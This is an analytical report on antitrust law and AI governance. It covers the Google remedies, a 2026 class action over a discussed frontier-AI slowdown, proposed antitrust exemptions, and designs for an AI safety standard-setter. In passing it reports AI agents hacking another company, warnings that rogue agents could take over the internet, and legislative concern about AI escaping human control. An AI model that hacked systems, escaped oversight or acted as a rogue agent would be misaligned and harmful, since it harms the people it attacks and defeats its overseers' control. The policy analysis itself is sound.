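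The judge instead ordered Google to share data with qualified rivals and to supply them with search results and advertisements, known as syndication. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, explains that a rival may use syndication for at most 40 per cent of its queries in the first year, and that this share is meant to decline. Someone has to measure the share, decide how fresh the shared data must be, and check that nobody can identify individual users from it.

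Judge Mehta gave much of this work to a five-member technical committee. Its members must have expertise in some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security. Arnao and colleagues want the committee to act before rivals complain, because a company can follow the wording of an order and still design its product to defeat its purpose. They cite the French competition authority's fine against Google for failing to cooperate with a monitor, among other breaches.

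### The advertising ruling

Judge Leonie Brinkema faced a similar choice in a separate case. In April 2025 she found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for software that sells advertising space on websites. Google had tied together DFP, which manages a publisher's advertising space, and AdX, which runs the auctions. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code that chooses the winning advertisement.

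She refused both requests on 2 September 2026, writing that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" (quoted in National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*). Google's engineers had an advantage in arguing about such risks. Google claimed in a brief that the government's main technical expert had conceded that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did, and that the government's main economist, questioned by the judge, had agreed that well-written and well-enforced rules would make a sale unnecessary. These are one party's descriptions of the testimony, but they show how hard it is for an outside expert to contradict the people who built a system.

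The judge could leave some technical disagreements unresolved. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that the two sides had proposed largely overlapping rules of conduct by the end of the trial, so the main question was whether a sale was needed as well. She decided that question partly on legal grounds, because the government had not shown a close enough link between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly. In place of the source code, she required Google to explain how DFP selects advertisements and to provide a data file for each one, which a publisher can check without understanding the code. The file gives the competing prices, any adjustments and the reason the winner was chosen.

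A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code will supervise compliance for six years, with help from a technical committee. The government had asked for 15 years. Judge Brinkema avoided a complicated sale, but the supervision will also be complicated, and the U.S. Supreme Court in *Trinko* thought judges should avoid that kind of task.

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argued that the judge deferred too much to Google and played down evidence that the company replaced each unpopular practice with a new one and had broken similar orders abroad. Montoya works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and she contributed to Arnao and colleagues' report. Her criticism is strongest on enforcement, since a company with a record of evasion needs a better-informed supervisor than a cooperative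 company does.

Neither Google committee has much of a record yet. Google's appeal in the search case challenges both the committee's oversight and the data sharing, though in May 2026 Judge Mehta refused to suspend part of his order during the appeal. Koenig (2026) reported in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that by the end of October, almost a year after his final judgment, Mehta was complaining that preparations were still dragging on. In the advertising case, the parties must file their first status report within 90 days of the judgment taking effect.

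The search committee has begun to answer technical questions. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reported in mid-November that the committee had told Judge Mehta that Google could share search results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answers on retrieved material. Without the committee, Mehta would have had to choose between the accounts of Google's engineers and those of its rivals' engineers. But Koenig describes the committee as appointed by the Justice Department, so Google may not accept it as neutral.

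## Frontier AI developers: the 2026 dispute over a coordinated slowdown

Most of the disputes so far concerned an existing rule or standard. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued over limits that the leading frontier developers had discussed in public but not adopted. The developers' chief executives had endorsed an essay calling for slower progress, and the subscribers claimed that these endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement.

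### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he warned that swarms of rogue AI agents, programs that act with little human direction, could take over the internet in as little as six months. That summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face.

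Amodei expected antitrust law to obstruct talks between the companies. He thought the government should mediate the talks "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An American agency can promise not to sue the companies itself, but private plaintiffs can still sue unless a statute stops them.

Three rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the whole idea, calling the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt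 them.

### The class action

The subscribers filed their suit on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes four named plaintiffs who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They argue that customers get less for their subscriptions if the main rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition.

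According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware attributes the statement to the leading labs, but it would be much weaker evidence of coordination between them if employees had signed it only for themselves.

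The plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" that lets the companies restrain one another instead of each answering for its own products. They do not deny that AI development may need to slow down, or object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. In their view, the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the U.S. Supreme Court told the engineers in *Professional Engineers*.

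The suit appears to be at an early stage, and Legal 500 still described it as new on 8 November. The name *Buist v. Anthropic* comes from a ChatGPT-written commentary that Hetzscholdt posted as *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (2026). The defendants will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, and they have several arguments for dismissal.

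Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by rivals alone is not enough. The chief executives can argue that they endorsed an idea but made no agreement, because nobody fixed how much to slow down or for how long. The plaintiffs could answer with *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema chain had sent film distributors the same letter, naming all of them as recipients and asking each to restrict how cinemas showed its films after their first run. The Court inferred an agreement without direct proof that the distributors had discussed it with one another. Amodei's essay resembles that letter, but the distributors largely did what the chain asked. The plaintiffs still have to show that the AI companies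 slowed down because of one another.

*Noerr* immunity covers petitioning the government, so it protects Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's support for federal rules, but not a private agreement to slow down in the meantime.

The plaintiffs would have to show measurable harm from an agreement that made their subscriptions worse. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that the leaders of both companies pointed in late November to their own voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models. A company may lawfully pause on its own, so an economist would have to separate those delays from any the companies agreed on.

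Even a tiny harm to each subscriber could add up to a large award. If a jury found that an agreed four-month delay had made a subscription worth $2 less each month, each subscriber would have lost $8. Trebled damages would be $24 each, or $240 million for a class of 10 million. The plaintiffs could also ask for an injunction, which requires only a threat of harm.

### Who wants an exemption

Anthropic's Amodei asked for legal protection for certain conversations, while OpenAI's Altman thought the work could begin without it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies made a larger request, asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Protecting talks about safety would affect competition far less than protecting an agreement to delay products.

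Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*), meaning that the leading companies could use both to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

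Two officials from the previous administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Antitrust Division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on security.

Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thought that many of the companies' fears were genuine but that commercial considerations were also important. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the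 best closed American ones. A company with such a short lead might gain from a pause that also bound its cheaper competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also doubted that a waiver would be fair to them.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Their argument would be stronger if a company had named a safety project that it dropped because of antitrust law, but no such project has come to light. Developers also already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of them founded in 2023. Still, there may be dropped projects that never became public, because a company's lawyers can stop a proposal before anyone outside hears of it.

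Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected even to weighing safety against competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and the agencies are not experts on safety.

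### Threat data, common tests and limits on pace

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of cooperation as one. A company that warns a rival about a hacker poses little threat to competition, while four companies that agree to release nothing for a year pose a serious one.

Sharing information about threats is the easiest form of coordination to defend. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a group is using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude, and gives OpenAI and Google the group's payment details and typical prompts. Under the rule of reason, the benefit is obvious, and rivals learn nothing about prices from the exchange. The companies would take more risk if they also told each other when their next models would be ready, or agreed that none of them would serve a particular customer. They can avoid making such an agreement if each company decides for itself whom to block.

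Common tests also have a good defence, because they help customers compare models. The main danger is exclusion, since a test that costs $5 million to run would be a minor expense for Google but could keep a small developer off the market. A court would ask whether the group had let other developers take part and whether a cheaper test would have worked. The cooperative research Act can limit damages for joint testing, but it would not protect developers that persuaded cloud companies to refuse to host any model that failed.

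Agreed limits on the pace of development or on release are the hardest to defend, and much depends on the ancillary-restraints doctrine. Judge William Howard Taft set out the doctrine in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898), a case about iron-pipe makers who rigged bids. Courts apply the rule of reason to an ancillary restraint, meaning one that is subordinate to a lawful joint activity and reasonably necessary for it. They may condemn per se a "naked" restraint, which serves no purpose except to limit competition.

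Suppose two developers test each other's new models for the ability to break into hospital computers, and agree that neither will release its model until the results arrive in 30 days. The delay is probably ancillary to the joint test because it makes the test useful. If four developers instead agree not to train any larger model for a year, the pause would be the whole agreement, with no joint project that needs it.

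The Justice Department challenged an agreement of this kind in 1969, when it sued the main American car makers for agreeing to hold back competition in pollution-control devices. The car makers settled. The European emissions decision of 2021 rested on a similar theory. AI developers, unlike the car makers, would say that their agreement gave the public more protection. They could also argue that judges should use the per se rule only for familiar restraints, and that no court has studied a pause in AI development.

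Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to show that the pause helped competition. They could argue that it gave subscribers more reliable models. But, as with the boiler code, that defence is weaker where the danger falls on outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital that a rogue agent attacks. Their best practical argument, that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals, would probably fail because, like the engineers' argument, it rests on the claim that competition causes the danger. A judge might therefore never reach the technical question of how long a safe pause would need to be.

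### What the agencies can promise

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One option is a business review letter, in which the Antitrust Division says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it before carrying it out. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. One of the Chamber's experts wanted "prompt (!)" replies, which suggests that companies often wait a long time.

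A favourable letter makes a government lawsuit much less likely, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so the subscribers in California could still sue. The letter also covers only the plan the companies described, so they would have to ask again if they wanted to turn a joint test into a joint pause.

In 2000 the Antitrust Division wrote such a letter for the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted electricity companies to share information about cyberattacks. The Division and the Federal Trade Commission applied the same reasoning to all industries in 2014, when they said in a policy statement that sharing technical information such as malware signatures was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq calls the statement a useful model for AI threats, but notes that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate on capabilities, the pace of development or release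 dates.

Companies once had broader guidance. The two agencies' guidelines on collaborations among competitors, published in 2000, described safety zones in which the agencies would not normally challenge a joint project. For research, at least three other independent groups had to have the means and the incentive to do similar work. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had formed one project, it would have needed three comparable developers outside it to qualify. The zones did not cover naked restraints.

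The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Ferguson, then one of the Commission's five members, voted against the withdrawal. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance after the AI dispute began. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain how they would treat a short delay attached to a joint test, but the guidelines could not protect a year-long pause from a private suit.

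### The White House accord and *Socony-Vacuum*

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. A company that hires an auditor because of the accord faces little antitrust risk, since its rivals can still compete on price, quality and speed.

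A president's signature would not protect the companies if they agreed to a slowdown. The U.S. Supreme Court considered official encouragement in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the mid-1930s, large oil companies in the Midwest arranged to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from pushing down prices, with each company taking responsibility for one or more refiners. The companies told the courts that federal officials had known of the programme and approved it.

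The Court upheld their convictions. Justice Douglas wrote that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programmes or tacitly approved them. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 gave immunity only to companies that followed a set procedure, which the oil companies had not done. The AI companies are in a weaker position because no statute offers antitrust immunity for the accord.

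### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 does offer a procedure. The government can bring companies together to make a "voluntary agreement" that helps national defence, and the companies gain a defence to antitrust claims, including private ones. The government used it in 2020 to let manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate deliveries during the Covid-19 pandemic.

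The administration must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The companies then negotiate with a federal official present, and a full record is kept. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Antitrust officials monitor the companies afterwards, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. A company that relies on the defence in court must prove that it stayed within the agreement.

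The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so it might cover an agreement to delay models that can attack power stations. A general slowdown would be harder to fit into the definition. The main obstacle is political, because the administration would have to declare a threat that the president has called a hoax. The procedure also differs from what Amodei requested, because the Act requires officials to attend the companies' discussions and he thought the government need not take part in them.

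### The Schiff bill and the Latta amendment

Members of Congress had drafted an exemption before Amodei wrote his essay. In June, Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, prepared an amendment for the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, S. 5105 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

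The bill's sponsors mostly talked about China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) presented the bill as a defence against espionage. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) stressed distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. The document also reported that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models.

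But both texts cover risks well beyond espionage, including help with making biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, AI systems that escape human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make those dangers more likely. Both exempt companies that exchange information about these risks in good faith. Both also address agreements to delay AI work, but in different ways.

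| | Schiff's bill | Latta's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delay | Agree to delay or limit AI development, testing or release | Exchange information or assistance in order to coordinate a delay |
| Whom they must notify first | The head of the Antitrust Division | The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission |
| Who must prove that the purpose was genuine | The companies | The companies |
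| How the government can respond | Ask a court for an injunction, which the exemption will not prevent if the companies cannot prove their purpose or the delay would probably increase AI risks overall | Decide that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive, which ends the exemption, and ask a court for an injunction |

Schiff's wording gives companies more protection. It covers the agreement itself, whereas a plaintiff could argue that Latta's covers only the discussions leading up to it. Under Latta's text, an agency decision against the companies could also end their exemption before any court had considered the evidence.

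Under both texts, the companies only have to give notice and need not wait for a reply, so they could begin a joint pause the day after sending a letter. The public could not see the letter. Both texts state that the exemption for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or market division, but neither repeats this limit for agreements about delay. Large developers might therefore try to defend a pause that also shut out a smaller rival.

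The companies would then have to prove that reducing risk was their "exclusive purpose", which both texts define as allowing no more than an insubstantial part for any other purpose. A pause can reduce danger and also save a company a great deal on computing, so plaintiffs would demand internal emails to find out which mattered more. A judge would usually need evidence to decide a question of motive, so the exemption might not end a suit early. Companies that fear the cost of litigation would still have some reason to hold back from a coordinated pause.

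Schiff's bill could also require a judge to consider the technical question again. If the Attorney General argued that a pause would increase risk overall, for example by letting a careless foreign developer take the lead, the court would have to compare forecasts about AI. Neither text would have protected the pact that the California plaintiffs allege, because they describe an exchange of public statements, not a plan that the companies had first submitted to the government. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission.

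Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. On 23 July, Latta introduced a House version of the Schiff bill, H.R. 9914, which the House referred to its Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House had passed its defence bill the day before, by 219 votes to 206, and the timing suggests that it had not adopted Latta's amendment. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not mention the amendment among the defence bill's technology provisions.

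Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation. By late November, lawmakers were working to add limits on chip exports to the final bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that party leaders had agreed to include those limits. They had not yet published the final text, so the exemption could still be in it. If it is not, both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

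## An AI safety standard-setter: five designs tested against the cases

No American body yet has general legal power to decide whether a frontier AI model is safe enough to release. Companies, officials and members of Congress have proposed several such bodies, and the proposals differ mainly in who would decide and how closely the government would control the body. Those differences would largely determine what a developer could do if the body rejected its model.

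Suppose a developer with 200 employees seeks approval for a new model. Expert testers try 1,000 times to get the model to help break into a simulated hospital network, and the model fails if more than five attempts succeed. The small developer relies on a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, but the testers attack the model alone. Three attempts succeed with the filter and 40 without it. A larger rival trains its models to refuse such requests unaided, and one of its engineers had proposed leaving filters out of the test. The small developer is refused approval and loses $10 million in sales before it can retrain the model.

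The rival's engineer may have had an honest reason, since a thief who copies a model can run it without the filter, but he may also have known which competitors would fail. The table shows the likely result under each design, assuming Congress passes no new exemption for developers' agreements.

| Design | Whom the developer could sue | Protection the defendants would claim | What the court would ask about the test | What the developer could win |
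|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | The agency | The agency is outside the Sherman Act, and *Noerr* covers the rival's advice | Did the agency give good reasons for leaving out filters? | A new decision |
| Private body that Congress creates and an agency supervises | The supervising agency, after internal appeals | Implied preclusion and regulatory immunity | Did the supervisor give good reasons for accepting the test? | A new decision |
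| Verifier designated under California's SB 813 | The verifier, and perhaps the rival | State-action immunity, which would probably fail | Did the refusal harm competition, when nobody needs the approval? | Treble damages |
| Private standards body | The body and the rival | None, though the 2004 Act may limit the body's damages | Did the rival control the drafting, and did the experts have an objective reason? | Up to $10 million from a qualifying body or $30 million from the rival |
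| Agreement among developers | Every company that joined | None, unless the Defense Production Act applies | Perhaps nothing, if the companies boycotted models that failed | Up to $30 million from any one of them |

### A federal agency

None of the proposals for a federal agency is law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress create an expert agency with power over safety testing, competition and data protection. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework modelled on bank licensing but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Under her framework, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release (*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*,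 Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a much narrower draft. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Under such a law, the small developer could probably keep selling its model, because the government would have to prove the danger in court before excluding it. That would protect small companies well, but a generalist judge would have to decide a technical question in an emergency.

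President Trump's administration prefers voluntary measures. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should respond to AI threats. Democrats will control Congress by then, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts an uphill battle for them, partly because Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

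If an agency refused the small developer's model, *Flamingo* would rule out an antitrust suit against the agency. The developer would instead ask a federal court to set aside the refusal as arbitrary. The court would defer to the agency on how likely thieves are to steal a model, but would expect it to have considered the obvious alternative of testing the model with its filter. If the agency had not explained why it rejected that alternative, it could lose, as the car-safety agency did in *State Farm*.

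The developer would have little chance against the rival, because giving an agency technical advice is petitioning. Some appeals courts would make an exception for deliberately false evidence in a proceeding that resembles a trial. Even if the developer won against the agency, it would not recover its $10 million, and the agency could refuse the model again with better reasons.

### A private body under federal supervision

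In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), independent technical experts would sit on its board, the industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. The body would work with national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google had published a similar framework in June.

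Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it by late July. In mid-August officials presented a FINRA-style plan to Trump and the leading developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump he opposed the plan, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, preferred voluntary ratings like those the film industry gives its own films, according to the Chinese-language report by 张, *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*.

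The White House had not publicly chosen between the two plans when Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord on 29 September. Daws wrote in October that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). No such body appears to exist yet.

If Congress created a body like FINRA, the small developer could appeal through the same stages as a broker whom FINRA disciplines, ending in a federal court. An antitrust suit would probably fail if the supervisor had approved the test and could reverse the refusal, since a jury could contradict the supervisor's judgment of the test. The body could also claim the immunity from damages that protects FINRA when it regulates. The rival would probably share the protection for its work on the approved test, but not for a private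 deal outside the body, such as persuading cloud companies to drop the small developer.

Congress could remove much of this protection by adding a savings clause to the statute that named the antitrust laws. Courts would then probably follow *Trinko* and the credit default swap case and refuse to find implied preclusion. The developer could then sue the body or the rival, but it would still have to prove an antitrust violation.

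The protection also depends on Congress passing a statute. The SEC has power over securities, but nobody has explained what authority it would have over the safety of an AI model. If Clayton simply gave the industry his approval, membership would be voluntary and no statute would let an agency review the body's decisions. A court would probably treat it as a private standards body, and the government's encouragement would protect it no more than it protected the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

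### California's verifiers

California's governor signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, designates independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria for choosing these organizations and develop procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

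A verifier must show expertise in assessing AI risks, and it proposes its own tests and methods when it applies. The company it assesses may pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each year the verifier must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

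The agency therefore supervises the verifiers' qualifications and conduct, but the law does not require it to review their verdicts on particular models. The law also expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a qualifying audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

Earlier drafts offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the amendments from a version in which the state attorney general would have chosen the verifiers and certification would have been a defence to injury claims. A later draft reduced the defence to a presumption that the certified developer had taken reasonable care. Either benefit would have made being refused certification more damaging, and an antitrust suit over the refusal more worthwhile.

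Suppose a verifier uses the rival's test and fails the small developer's model as a result. The verifier might claim state-action immunity, but it is a private firm, so it would have to meet both requirements in *Midcal*. The law does not express a policy of replacing competition, and no official reviews whether leaving out filters was sensible.

The verifier would have a better defence on the facts. The small developer could still sell its model, as the pump-rod maker could sell its rods in *Consolidated Metal Products*, or it could hire another verifier that tests models with their filters on. A claim would be stronger if customers accepted only one verifier's reports and the rival, as that verifier's largest client, had influenced it. Demand for audits may grow because an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note.

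The rival would be safer if its engineer had proposed the test in one of the agency's working groups. *Noerr* would protect the proposal as advice to the state, and the state would decide what to publish. If engineers from competing companies agreed in the corridor to use only one verifier, *Noerr* would not protect that agreement.

### A private standards body

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a private standards body for frontier AI. Mark Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026) described it as a forerunner of a self-regulatory organization. At the time, every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, but membership was voluntary and no agency supervised the Forum.

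The White House accord could create private standards by another route. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the auditors all adopted the same test and customers came to expect it, it would work like a boiler code.

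The small developer's case would then depend on how the body had adopted the test, and a court might never have to decide how a filter should count. If a balanced committee had known whom the engineer worked for, heard the argument about theft and recorded its reasons, the body would have a strong defence. If the engineer had written the rule and then interpreted it alone, as Hardin did in *Hydrolevel*, the body could be liable even though most of its members knew nothing about it.

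If the developer proved its $10 million loss, a body that qualified under the 2004 Act would owe no more than that amount plus legal fees, while the rival could owe $30 million. A court could also order a new vote without the rival's engineer. Even the lower amount would ruin a small non-profit, so it has a good reason to test models with their filters on, regardless of what its experts think about theft.

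Sacks's film-ratings model would face similar claims. In *Tropic Film v. Paramount Pictures* (1970), the producer of *Tropic of Cancer* argued that the film's X rating was part of an unlawful restraint, but a federal judge refused to suspend the rating while the case continued. Cinemas could still show X-rated films. An AI rating would carry more antitrust risk if the large cloud companies, some of which develop their own models, agreed to host only models with good ratings.

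### An agreement among developers

Developers could also agree directly on a test and refuse to deal with companies whose models fail it. They have publicly discussed a joint slowdown, which prompted the class action in California, but no such agreement on tests is known.

An agreement of this kind carries the greatest antitrust risk for its members. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved per se treatment of such exclusions mainly for groups with market power or control over something rivals need to compete. Four developers that persuaded the main cloud companies to turn away the small developer might fit that description. The court could then condemn the boycott without considering any argument about filters. If it applied the rule of reason instead, the developers would have to show that the test improved competition, and *Professional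 Engineers* would bar them from arguing that competition itself had made hospitals unsafe.

Each member would be liable for the whole award. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a company that pays antitrust damages cannot make the other participants contribute. A minor member could therefore have to pay most of the $30 million, which would make careful companies reluctant to join even a sensible scheme.

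In a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggested using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement on testing while Congress worked on a statute. Developers would send draft guidelines to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, and the government could then require its own suppliers to follow them. If the exclusion fell within the approved agreement, the companies would have a defence against the small developer's claim. The small developer would have to challenge the government's approval or show that the companies had gone beyond the agreement.

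### Presidential control of the supervisor

A supervised body is only as independent as its supervisor allows. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although Congress had allowed commissioners to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. According to Thomas, the Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* now lets the president remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

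A president could therefore dismiss an official who refused to approve a favoured company's model. Zuckerberg seems to have understood how much appointments matter, since he urged Trump to staff any AI regulator with people who shared his light-touch views. A court could still overturn an approval or refusal that the agency could not justify, but political pressure often leaves nothing for a court to review. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models, then lifted the controls after informal negotiations.

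Thomas concluded that the independence of an AI regulator would have to come from the private body's board. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, compared with 12 to 10 at FINRA.

This would work only if the courts accepted that the body was private. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that inspects auditors. Congress had called it a private corporation, but the SEC appointed its members, and the parties agreed that they were officers of the United States. The Supreme Court held that Congress had protected them too strongly from removal. Thomas would let the supervisor veto candidates but not appoint them, which seems safer. His suggestion that Congress might name the first independent members is riskier,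 because a court could see them as government appointees.

### How much control the Constitution requires

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The doctrine's most important recent test involves horse racing.

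Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority in 2020 to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. At first, the Commission could only check whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the statute. In November 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that this gave the Commission too little control. Six weeks later Congress gave the Commission power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits accepted the amended rule-making system.

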